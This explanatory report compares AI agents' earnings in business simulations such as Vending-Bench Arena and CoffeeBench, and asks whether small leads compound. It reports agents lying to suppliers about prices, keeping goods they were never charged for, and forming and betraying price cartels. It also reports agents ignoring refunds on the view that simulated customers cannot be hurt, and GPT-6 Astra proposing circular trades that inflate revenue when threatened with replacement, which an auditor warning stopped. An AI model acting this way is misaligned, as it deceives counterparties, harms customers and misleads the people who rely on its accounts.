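Usage fees also reduce the lead of the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so Astra's $1,087 lead over Sol in earnings shrinks to $381.

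### Where the money came from

An agent's final balance reflects everything it did in a year, so nobody can separate exactly what it earned through good management from what it took from others. The available details give a rough idea of how the two amounts compare.

Supplier prices seem to matter most. Andon Labs says that the best models work at a steady rate all year and find low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by switching suppliers. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent that sells a drink for $2.15 makes $0.65 if it paid $1.50 for the drink and $1.40 if it paid $0.75.

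Some of these discounts came from lying. In one single-shop run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. At 30 cans a day, saving 35 cents per can would be worth about $3,800 over a year. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut with a false claim. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for.

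Agents can get good prices without lying, though. Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie, and Astra earned the most of any model. GPT-5.5 also quoted suppliers its real prices in the round where it beat Opus 4.7, which invented competing offers.

Keeping the machine full is basic good management, but Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. It also priced Coke well above its competitors and, citing "premium positioning", refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. Mistakes like these send customers to rivals, even if the rivals do nothing clever themselves.

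Price agreements make customers pay more. After Opus 4.8 joined one, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. An increase of that size would raise the margin from $0.50 to $1.18 on a drink that costs the shop $1.50 and had sold for $2.00.

But an agreement that every rival keeps raises all their earnings and does little to decide who wins. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games and came last. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and came second. In September none of the three models colluded, and even the last of them finished with more money than July's winner. The September models were newer and probably better at running a shop, so their results don't prove that cartels are useless, but they suggest that running the shop well was worth more than colluding.

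Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 little money. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If the two received similar complaints, ignoring them saved Opus 5 about $108 per game, around 1.5% of its balance. Opus 5 reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails, but a real shop would lose some of those customers for good.

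The agents' treatment of customers may partly reflect the artificial setting. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that believes nobody can be hurt might behave better in a real shop, or it might fail to recognize that the shop is real.

### Breaking a price agreement

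An agent can take sales from its rivals by promising to hold a price and then cutting it. Inc. Russia reports that in the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately dropped its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and earns $6.50. If Sol cuts its price by one cent, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20. Its rivals lose $13.00 between them, of which $12.70 goes to Sol and 30 cents to customers.

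The trick doesn't last if rivals check prices. Opus matched the $2.14 price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

The loss from a broken agreement lasts longer when the victim doesn't notice the breach. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting Kimi. In the example above, a week without water sales would cost Kimi about $45. Kimi finished roughly $4,000 behind the others, so such tricks could explain most of the gap only if Kimi fell for them constantly, on many products. Weak purchasing or poor stocking is a likelier cause.

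Agents also tried to control rivals by supplying them. Opus 5 acted as a wholesaler, offering the others bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatening a price war if they refused. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on its supply chain. This is the most worrying tactic for anyone who expects small leads to grow, because it would turn a purchasing advantage into control over a rival's prices. Neither model won its round with this tactic.

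### Is trust the weak spot?

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 while breaking far fewer agreements. Opus 5 broke 11, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Sol did trick a model that earns more than it does when both work alone, but the counts of broken agreements don't fit the idea that deceit explains its win.

GPT-5.5's win over the higher-ranked Opus 4.7 is an even clearer counterexample. GPT-5.5 refunded its customers and told suppliers the truth, and its worst recorded conduct was joining some price cartels. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received. So a lower-ranked model can win without misleading anyone, and the single-shop ranking may be a poor guide to how a model handles competition.

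Some agents lost a lot of money by trusting the wrong parties, mostly suppliers. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". That is 18 times an agent's starting money and more than GPT-5.5's average balance for a whole year.

Opus 4.8 was the newer model but still gullible, so we shouldn't assume that each release will be harder to fool. As a possible explanation, Petersson points to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, according to which the company had removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills. Andon Labs suspected that the model reasoned too much. At its maximum setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which filled its working memory and forced it to summarise and discard its history more than twice as often.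 At a lower setting it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Both explanations could be true, and neither has much to do with general intelligence.

Real customers exploit trust too. Andon Labs let Gemini 3.1 Pro run a café in Stockholm, where a customer wrote in claiming to have been given a 99% discount, and Gemini explained how to get the barista to apply it. The company later replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was harder to fool but also turned down an offer of promotion that Petersson thought could have been worth accepting.

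### Far below a good human strategy

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is about a quarter of that.

The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good plan could earn in a shop without rivals, and no person is known to have earned it. The best Arena balance in the table, $10,530, is a sixth of that, but three machines competing for the same customers could hardly make $63,000 each.

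Even so, the estimate suggests that skill can improve results far more here than in a second-price auction, where GPT-5-mini was already almost perfect. The best model could still quadruple its earnings by buying and selling better, without taking anything from a rival. The best score on the single-shop test has been rising by about $820 a month, and at that pace would take nearly five years to reach $63,000.

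## CoffeeBench: six firms in one supply chain

In Vending-Bench Arena, the suppliers were part of the simulation, so a shop's gain from a cheap supply contract was not recorded as a loss for anyone else. In *CoffeeBench*, the suppliers and trade customers are also agents trying to make money, and each has its own accounts. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and KPMG's Japanese audit firm built it. Their data let readers check whose income fell when the best model did well.

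### From the farm to the shop

Two farmers grow green coffee beans, two roasters buy and roast them, and two retailers sell the roasted coffee to simulated shoppers. A run lasts 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000 and a little stock, and is told to earn as much net income as possible. In the main runs, the tested model controls Roaster A at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 controls the other five firms at its "high" setting.

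Coffee comes in two grades, commodity and specialty. A kilogram of commodity beans costs a farmer about $2 to grow. Roasting it costs $3 and removes 15% of its weight. A roaster that pays the farmer $4 therefore spends ($4 + $3) / 0.85 = $8.24 per kilogram of roasted coffee, and makes $6.76 if a retailer pays $15. Shoppers never pay more than $30.

A firm sells by posting a listing with an asking price. Buyers submit offers, which the seller accepts or rejects. There are no formal counteroffers, but the agents can message each other and bid again. Each action takes 30 simulated minutes, which allows at most 20 a day.

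The agents also have to manage stock and credit. Roasted coffee expires after 21 days, and a firm whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt. Demand quadruples during a two-week festival, and the agents know its dates but not its size. One farm has lower costs but often ships late or sends less than ordered, which buyers can learn only from experience.

### The middle-tier model came first

Each model played three times, and the table gives the averages. The last column shows the fees for running the tested model. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold.

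| Roaster A | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin | Usage fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% | $156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $28,272 | 29% | $34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $22,823 | 28% | $60 |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% | none |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $24,872 | 23% | $38 |
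| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% | $2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% | $20 |
| Program that does nothing | −$2,806 | $0 | 0% | none |

The last row is the baseline, a roaster that only waits. It pays $2,700 in daily costs, throws away $176 of expired stock and earns about $70 in interest. Gemini also lost money, but about $2,600 less than the baseline.

Sonnet and Astra are too close to rank, because Sonnet's income varied by about $3,500 from run to run. Both earned far more than the rest. Sonnet earned almost three times as much as Opus, the larger model from the same company, and its fees were about a quarter of Opus's.

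The comparison between Sonnet and Opus depends on the *harness*, the software that passes a model's commands to the simulation and returns the results. With a different harness, Opus earned $12,194 and Sonnet $17,009, so Sonnet's lead shrank from 186% to 39%. Opus's results also varied by about $7,700 between runs. Sonnet came first with both harnesses, but its original lead over Opus reflected the harness as much as the two models.

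Smaller models have beaten larger ones in other business simulations. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), where agents allocate a company's money under uncertainty, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored 4.9 times as high as the 397-billion version and beat every closed model tested.

### Cheap beans and firm prices

Sonnet and Astra each made a gross profit of about $18,000. Astra sold more, while Sonnet had a higher margin. Opus sold slightly more than Sonnet but at less than half the margin.

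Much of Sonnet's margin came from buying beans cheaply. Its offers averaged 15% below the asking price, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models. It paid about $4 per kilogram, while the others paid $5 to $7. In the earlier example, paying $6 instead of $4 raises the roaster's spending to $10.59 per kilogram of roasted coffee and cuts its profit by about a third, from $6.76 to $4.41.

The leaders also wrote their own trading scripts. One of Astra's scripts accepted any offer of at least $14.50 per kilogram for commodity coffee or $44 for specialty, provided the buyer would pay within 30 days. It also paid invoices that were due and listed unsold stock. The script saved no simulated time, because every command still took 30 minutes, but it made Astra's minimum prices hard to negotiate down. Scripting also let Astra take 1,071 actions with 396 calls to the model, while Opus needed 1,123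 calls for 1,211 actions.

### Who paid for Sonnet's lead

The next table shows what all six firms earned, in thousands of dollars, depending on who ran Roaster A. It combines the two farmers and the two retailers.

| Roaster A | Farmers | Roaster A's income | Roaster B's income | Retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.5 | 14.4 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
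| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.4 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
| Rule-based program | 4.5 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Program that does nothing | 0.7 | −2.8 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

The farmers made $3,100 in total when Sonnet was the roaster, compared with $5,000 to $13,000 when the roaster was one of the other language models. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely a transfer from its suppliers.

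Sonnet's gain over Gemini, a weak model, came mostly from running the business better, while its gain over Astra, a strong one, came mostly at the farmers' expense. With Sonnet in place of Gemini, Roaster A earned $16,100 more and the farmers earned $5,700 less, but the six firms together earned $14,500 more. With Sonnet in place of Astra, Roaster A earned about $1,500 more, the farmers earned $7,400 less, and the six firms together earned about $10,000 less. The simulation keeps no accounts for shoppers, so some of the extra profit may have come from them.

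Opus instead gave up profit to its retailers by selling at low prices. They earned $35,800, more than in any other model's runs.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on rivals more directly. Eight companies compete for the same customers over 500 simulated days. The researchers replaced one model at a time with a fixed program, kept everything else the same, and compared what the other seven firms earned. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than the program did in its place, and its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less than they did against the program. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the program, but its rivals also earned $350,000 more.

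Sol and Astra had similar gains but opposite effects on the other firms. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity and took customers from its rivals. With Astra in the market, rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. Yan and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses. Only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were fairly stable across repeated runs. The markets with all eight models also lost money overall, so Astra reduced losses rather than making the market profitable.

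### Weaker partners, other seats and less reasoning

Sugiura and colleagues repeated the test in shorter, 30-day runs with a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash with reasoning turned off, running the other five firms. The five models they tested ranked in the same order, but the strong ones gained far more from the change than the weak ones.

| Roaster A, 30 days | Other firms run by Sonnet 5.5 | Other firms run by Qwen3.8-Flash |
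|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4,324 | $7,920 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,046 | $7,437 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,854 | $3,456 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1,122 | $1,168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $740 | $783 |

Sonnet's lead over Kimi grew from about $3,600 to $7,100. A strong agent earns more when the firms around it are weak, while a weak agent's earnings barely change. The first firms to adopt a strong agent would therefore gain the most, as in Liang and Xu's supplier contracts.

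The ranking also depends on the role. Opus did best as a farmer, with $2,552, and Astra as a retailer, with $8,367. Sonnet came second in both roles. The best farmer earned only about twice as much as the worst, while the best roaster earned nearly six times as much as the worst. The gaps between the top farmers are within the noise.

The leading models earned much less at the lowest reasoning effort. Sonnet's 90-day income fell from $15,925 to $3,705 and Astra's from $14,369 to $4,538. Sonnet kept nearly the same margin but took 282 actions instead of 856 and sold less than half as much. Astra also cost more to run at low effort, $124 instead of $116, because it made nearly twice as many calls.

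More reasoning did not help every model. GLM and DeepSeek earned about the same at either effort setting, while Kimi and Gemini earned more at the low one. Gemini earned $4,164 at low effort and took 1,106 actions, compared with 766 at the higher setting. The number of actions a model took seems to explain a good part of the results, although Opus took the most and finished a distant third.

Sonnet's own runs contain a small mixed market because it ran the two roasters at different effort settings. The roaster at maximum effort made $15,900 and the one at high effort made $2,200. Part of this gap comes from which roaster each setting ran. When Sonnet ran both at maximum effort for 30 days, Roaster A made $3,800 and Roaster B made $2,800, a difference that Sugiura and colleagues do not explain. But an advantage of about a third is too small to account for a sevenfold gap. The advantage also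 does not affect the rankings, since each compares models running the same roaster.

### When a simple program does better

The rule-based program in CoffeeBench bases its prices on its own costs and recent market prices. It buys within its limits, clears stock that is about to expire, stocks up for the festival and pays on time. It earned more than GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini, though its results varied between runs by about $3,500, which is more than its average income. With the other harness, it beat only GLM and Gemini.

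Rule-based programs have done even better in simulations of whole companies. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a software start-up for 500 days, and no language model matched the rule-based program. Only three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. In *CEO Arena*, the program placed fourth against eight models, behind Astra, Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max. It had an advantage, because the researchers first tested candidate rules in 75 simulated worlds and chose from those.

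*FM-Bench* (2026), in which agents run a football club for 20 simulated years against rival clubs, found the opposite. Every language model got to the end, while the scripted programs failed in seven of their nine runs. But the models did not learn what players really cost, even after hundreds of rejected bids.

Fixed rules may do well when the main danger is a costly mistake, and badly when early decisions change the situation the rules were written for. Whether or not that explains the results, a model's lead over other models may be worth little if a cheap program can match it, and a coffee roaster should probably choose a few dozen lines of code over Gemini.

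### How the number of competitors limits the gain

Sugiura and colleagues warn that their rankings depend on having only two firms of each kind. A farmer who turns down Sonnet's low offer has only one other roaster to sell to. A farm that grows its daily limit of 40 kilograms of beans fills its 120-kilogram store in three days, so it can't hold out for long. With ten roasters bidding, a farmer could refuse an offer 15% below the asking price and sell to someone else, so the skill that put Sonnet first would matter much less.

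When the do-nothing program ran Roaster A, Roaster B had no competitor and made $15,700, while the farmers and retailers together made $1,600. The same model running Roaster B never averaged more than $3,500 against a rival run by a language model. Roaster B gained nearly as much from losing its only competitor as Roaster A did from replacing the worst model with the best.

With more sellers, a buyer can also rely less on bargaining. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies a purchasing platform that sends copies of its agent to several sellers at once, and concludes that the platform can search more widely instead of raising its price when there are more sellers. If each seller has a 30% chance of accepting a low offer, asking two sellers works 51% of the time and asking ten works 97% of the time. A mediocre agent that asks ten sellers will usually beat an excellent one that asks two.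 However, the extra conversations cost money, and more than one seller might accept.

Adding one competitor does not always lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues went from two AI sellers to three, the price rose from $1.80 to about $2.00, which is what a single owner of all three firms would charge under their market's demand formula. Prices fell only when they added a fourth seller. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, the three frontier models tested charged less with three sellers than with two, but still more than the competitive price.

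A market with many traders can still be inefficient, as it was with GPT-5.4's traders in Struski and colleagues' double auction. But the average price in each round stayed within 17% of the competitive level for all three models. Having many traders seems to do more to prevent bad prices for either side than to prevent missed deals.

### Room for improvement, but not for growth

Sugiura and colleagues estimated how much a roaster could make by assuming that both farms grow as much as they can and that each roaster gets half. After roasting, Roaster A would have 704 kilograms of specialty coffee to sell at $40 and 2,188 kilograms of commodity coffee to sell at $15, for a total of $60,980. Beans and roasting cost $24,921 and daily costs total $2,700, which leaves about $33,400. Sonnet averaged about half of that, and six of the eight models made less than a fifth of it.

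The estimate is generous because it assumes that farmers sell at cost and shoppers buy everything. At the roughly $4 that Sonnet paid for commodity beans, the same plan would earn about $5,500 less, so part of the remaining "room for improvement" would come from paying farmers less.

Cash and stock carry over from day to day, but as in Vending-Bench Arena, a firm that is ahead has little to spend its money on. A roaster can pay $2,500 to raise its daily limit from 50 kilograms of beans to 90. The two farms together grow at most 80, however, so a roaster that buys half the beans has no use for the upgrade. Only Astra bought it, in one of its three runs. Spare cash earns 5% interest a year, or $1.37 a day on $10,000.

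### Selling the same coffee back and forth

No model messaged the rival roaster in the main runs, so the roasters did not form an open cartel like the one in Vending-Bench Arena. Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target for a 30-day run and threatened to replace them if they missed it. In that run, GPT-6 Astra, running Roaster A, proposed *circular trades* to its rival. If each roaster sells ten kilograms to the other at $100 a kilogram, both record $1,000 of revenue, although neither has gained any money or coffee. Such a scheme harms anyone who relies on the accounts, such as an investor or a lender.

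A circular trade requires a partner to agree, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, while other rivals often accepted. When Astra ran both roasters, inflated trades happened in all three runs, and Roaster A reported $34,514 in revenue and $187 in profit.

The inflated trades stopped in all three runs when the instructions included an extra sentence saying that an outside auditor would review the agents' transactions and report any that were not at market prices. A sentence banning such trades as fraud worked equally well. The agents then tried to meet the target by selling real coffee below cost. Revenue halved, and Roaster A lost $2,065 with the auditor warning and $3,896 with the ban. The researchers counted only trades above a price threshold, so subtler schemes at near-market prices could have continued.

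An earlier version of the benchmark tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no circular trades under a revenue target. Newer models may be better at planning such schemes, but in the earlier test only one roaster had the target, so its rival had no reason to take part.

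## Market-Bench: how fast reinvested profit compounds

In CoffeeBench and Vending-Bench Arena, a firm that was ahead soon had little to spend its money on. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an agent that earns more can buy more stock in the next round. Twenty agents, each on a different language model, start with $22,500 apiece (treating the simulation's units as dollars) and trade for six rounds.

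### What happens in a round

A supplier offers a total of 1,000 units across eight products. The minimum prices range from $50 to $2,000 a unit, and the whole lot costs $300,000 at those prices. Agents submit sealed bids, the highest bidders get the stock first, and each winner pays its own bid. The researchers chose this first-price rule because a second-price rule would leave little strategy to test.

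Each agent then sets its shop prices and writes a slogan of up to 25 words. Two hundred buyers arrive, some of whom care mostly about price and others about ethics, hype or quality. The agents never see these tastes. For each buyer, software picks 12 of the 20 shops, favoring those whose slogans closely match the buyer's tastes. The buyer takes the cheapest offer among those shops that still have stock.

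Profit depended far more on getting stock than on advertising it. It had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of customer demand an agent could fill, but only 0.16 with how well the agent's slogans matched buyers' tastes. The Qwen3 30B-A3B agent never produced a valid bid and finished every run with its starting money.

A model could also fill more demand and still earn less. OpenAI's o3 filled 42% of the demand it received, nearly twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's 22%. But o3 kept 9.7% of its revenue as profit and Gemini kept 16.7%, so Gemini earned far more.

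### Two models took half the profit

The table shows averages over ten runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published profits. Final wealth includes unsold stock, valued at the price the agent paid.

| Model | Profit over six rounds | Share of all profit | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $36,589 | 31% | $59,089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $26,104 | 22% | $48,604 |
| o3 | $13,368 | 11% | $35,868 |
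| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $10,619 | 9% | $33,119 |
| GPT-4o | $7,619 | 6% | $30,119 |
| Phi-4 | $7,565 | 6% | $30,065 |
| The other 14, on average | $1,251 each | 15% in total | $23,751 each |

Zheng and colleagues call this pattern "winner-take-most". The term fits the profits, since two of the 20 models earned more than half of them, but it fits total wealth less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with 5% of all the money and ended with about 10% of the wealth, and only one model lost money on average.

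The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, towards 1, where one party has everything. In Market-Bench it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 over the six rounds, and the share held by the top four agents rose from 23% to 33%. By the end, about 40% of the agents were still active.

It is less clear whether the same models win every time. Zheng and colleagues write that a small group consistently earned high profits, but that agents often changed places in the ranking. They publish averages but not the winner of each run. The Gini coefficient of the average final wealth in the table is only 0.14. If the same models had led by the same margins in every run, it should have been close to the 0.21 from individual runs, so luck probably decided part of each outcome.

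The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about how current models would rank. Even among the models tested, size predicted earnings poorly. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, earned more than every other open-weight model, including one with 300 billion.

### A percentage lead and a fixed lead

Suppose agents A and B start with $1,000 each and reinvest everything. If A's money grows by 10% per round and B's by 8%, A leads by $20 after one round, and its lead widens by a larger amount each round. If A instead earns $100 per round and B $80, however much money they have, A also leads by $20 after one round, but its lead widens by only $20 each round.

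| Rounds | 10% growth | 8% growth | Ratio | $100 per round | $80 per round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1,772 | $1,587 | 1.12 | $1,600 | $1,480 | 1.08 |
| 25 | $10,835 | $6,848 | 1.58 | $3,500 | $3,000 | 1.17 |
| 100 | $13.8 million | $2.2 million | 6.3 | $11,000 | $9,000 | 1.22 |

With a percentage lead, the stronger agent ends up with nearly all the money if the game goes on long enough. If the lead is fixed instead, the dollar gap keeps growing, but the stronger agent never has more than 1.25 times as much money as the weaker one ($100 divided by $80).

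A percentage lead therefore requires the last dollar an agent invests to earn as much as the first. Few businesses work that way. A shop, for example, doesn't double its customers by doubling its stock.

### Which kind Market-Bench shows

Gemini 2.5 Pro's wealth rose by 163% in six rounds, which fits either compound growth of 17.5% per round or a constant gain of about $6,100 per round. After three rounds, it would have had about $36,500 with compound growth and $40,800 with constant gains. A few lucky auctions could hide a difference of that size.

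Gemini's money could not have kept growing by a fixed percentage for much longer. At 17.5% per round, it would have reached $300,000 after about ten more rounds, enough to buy everything the supplier offers at the minimum prices, and more money would not have let it buy more. A trader in a large financial market can grow much larger before reaching such a limit, because it can put most of its profit into the next trade.

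Margins also shrank over the six rounds, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to stronger competition. Inequality grew more slowly than compounding would predict. The Gini coefficient tripled between the first round and the last. It would have risen about fivefold if each model had earned its average profit in six equal instalments, and nearly sevenfold if each had grown by a constant percentage to the same final wealth. This comparison is rough, because luck in individual runs makes the early rounds look more unequal, but it gives no sign that the leaders were speeding up.

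Zheng and colleagues think the gap reinforced itself because agents that won stock early had money for later bids, while the others ran short of revenue. The second part of this explanation is doubtful. A failed bid costs nothing, so an agent that won no stock still had its $22,500, and an equal share of the supplier's stock cost $15,000 at the minimum prices. The losing agents could afford stock but mostly bid badly.

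Cash may have limited the leaders, though. In a sample opening bid, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to spend $22,545, slightly more than it had, while offering $1 above the minimum price for each product. An agent that bids like this can spend extra money as soon as it earns some. Reinvestment probably helped the best agents grow, but differences in skill explain most of the gap between them and the rest.

### Where reinvestment stops paying

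In *CEO Arena*, Yan and colleagues' 500-day market, companies can invest in product development, advertising and larger capacity. Each company starts with $516,000 in cash and stock. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, or 23%, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000. Qwen 3.8 Max roughly broke even, and the other five language models lost money.

The leaders had little use for more capital. Every company starts with enough capacity to ship 60 units a day, and Astra sold about 47 a day on average. Moving to the highest capacity costs $60,000, a small part of the starting cash, but a company cannot sell more than customers want. According to its notes, Astra cancelled an expansion and cut unused capacity. Advertising also has diminishing returns, and half of the goodwill it builds fades within about 27 days.

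The gaps were still large after 500 days, mostly because weak companies shrank. Astra ended with about 1.2 times as much as third-placed Qwen but nearly eight times as much as Doubao Seed 1.8, which lost $435,000 on average. Of the 216 companies in the main runs, 145 finished with less than they started with and 16 went bankrupt. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had $339,000 in cash when it raised its development budget to $75,000 a day and its advertising to more than $63,000 a day. It went bankrupt three days later.

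These results are better evidence than Market-Bench's on whether the same agents win repeatedly. In three runs under the same conditions, Astra always came first and Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao always took the last two places, while the middle positions changed. An agent can therefore lead consistently without increasing its lead.

Rivals also copy what works. In Market-Bench, every agent can see the others' past prices, slogans and sales, and by the last round their slogans had become nearly alike. Prompts are just as easy to copy. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) gave some GPT-5 agents a prompt that made them assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 14.3% of the work in their market, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 agents with a standard step-by-step prompt, but they would lose that lead if everyone copied the prompt.

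### Customers who follow the crowd

A lead can also grow without reinvestment if customers prefer the shop that is already popular. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CompeteAI*, found this in an early simulation of two restaurants competing for 50 customers over 15 days. GPT-4 ran both restaurants and played all the customers. Each day, the restaurants could change their menus, chefs and advertisements, and customers could read other diners' scores and comments before choosing.

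In one run, most customers chose the first restaurant on day one and gave it an average score of 7.2, while the second got 6.0. The better score attracted more customers the next day, and their additional comments helped the restaurant improve its food and reputation. The second restaurant had few customers, so it learned little and nobody noticed its improvements. Zhao and colleagues call this the *Matthew effect*, a term from sociology for early advantages that bring further ones.

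A run counted as winner-take-all if one restaurant held more than 80% of the customers from day five to the end. This happened in six of nine runs where customers chose alone, but in only one of six where most customers chose in groups, such as families or colleagues. Groups were more willing to try something new and cared less about reputation. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about 12% of the time even if grouping made no difference, so it is uncertain whether groups make winner-take-all outcomes less likely.

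Both restaurants ran on the same model, yet small early differences, such as a cheaper menu, were enough to decide which one won the market. A stronger model might win the first day more often, and popularity would then widen its lead far beyond the difference in skill. But a weaker model that happened to start well could keep its lead the same way.

Copying slowed this process but did not stop it. In one run, the first restaurant advertised local ingredients on day two, and its rival did the same on day four. The rival added a "fusion bowl" on day five, which the first restaurant soon copied. Each idea gave its inventor an advantage for only a few days, but a stock of good reviews was harder to copy.

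Buyers in Market-Bench have no memory of earlier rounds, so agents cannot build a reputation. Repeat customers would probably help leading agents stay ahead for longer.

### Reputation over a hundred rounds

Chiu and colleagues built a job market that combines reputation with investment in skills. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train. Clients weigh each bidder's price against its public rating. Eight language models and two simple programs competed, so an equal share would have been 10% each.

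The leader, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, took 15.0% of the market, and GPT-5 took 14.2%. Each round offered 16 jobs and an agent could do at most three, so no agent could take more than about 19% when all the jobs were filled.

GPT-OSS and GPT-5 got ahead with little training, in 2.9% and 1.9% of rounds respectively, while Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and won 10.9% of the market. GPT-OSS won by bidding low, asking for 55% of the client's budget on average. Training also has diminishing returns in this simulation, because each session closes a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect skill. One session raises an agent's skill from 50% to 55%, but from 90% to only 91%.

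The result could be very different without the limit on jobs, since an AI agent can run many copies of itself. In separate simulations with 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues found that letting agents take more jobs at once concentrated the work among those with the best ratings. As in the restaurant simulation, a few agents came out far ahead without any difference in intelligence. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job but fell to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own ratings, because agents could specialise.

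### A random gift of money

The most direct test of whether having more money helps agents earn more comes from a simulated town in Nepal. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents work, shop and run businesses, all on the same model in the main runs. They gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random and compared them with the other 80. About 13 simulated days later, the recipients' lead was still 96.7% of its original size. It lasted but did not grow because the agents spent only 3% to 4% of the money, whereas people usually spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

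An agent's lead stops growing if it leaves its profits in the bank, even when investing them would be profitable. Market-Bench's agents had to buy stock every round to earn anything, which may be why they reinvested more readily.

Short runs of the town can also be misleading. Regmi and colleagues measured how closely agents' wealth rankings at the end of a run matched those at the start, where 1 means no change. The figure was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks, and 0.75 after 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that rich agents stay rich. Inequality fell slightly in the 26-week run. That was a single run, but all four 12-week runs showed more change in the rankings than any two-week run.

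### Paying for a better agent out of profit

Tomašev and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which wealth buys better agents, which earn more wealth. This loop would be the clearest way for a small lead to grow large, but none of the simulations described here lets agents buy a better model with their profits.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) comes closest, because its agents pay for their own thinking. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents start with 1,000 units of money each and answer questions for 25 rounds. They receive 100 units per answer and pay one unit for every token they write. In one version, a wrong answer costs 500 units, so writing 50 extra tokens pays off only if it cuts the chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points. A rich agent can afford to think for longer, but it still gets one question per round and earns at most 100 units from it, so leads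 grow by fixed amounts rather than in proportion to wealth.

The feared loop works only if the leader can buy something its rivals cannot afford. Sharp and colleagues point out that more capable models usually cost more per token, and that costs rise with task complexity. Yet in CoffeeBench even the most expensive model's fees were only about 2% of a firm's starting cash, so any firm could have afforded the best agent from the first day.

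The available evidence suggests that returns fall quickly as spending on the same agents increases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes measurements of AI agents that try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. This is one engineering task, and returns could differ in bargaining or purchasing.

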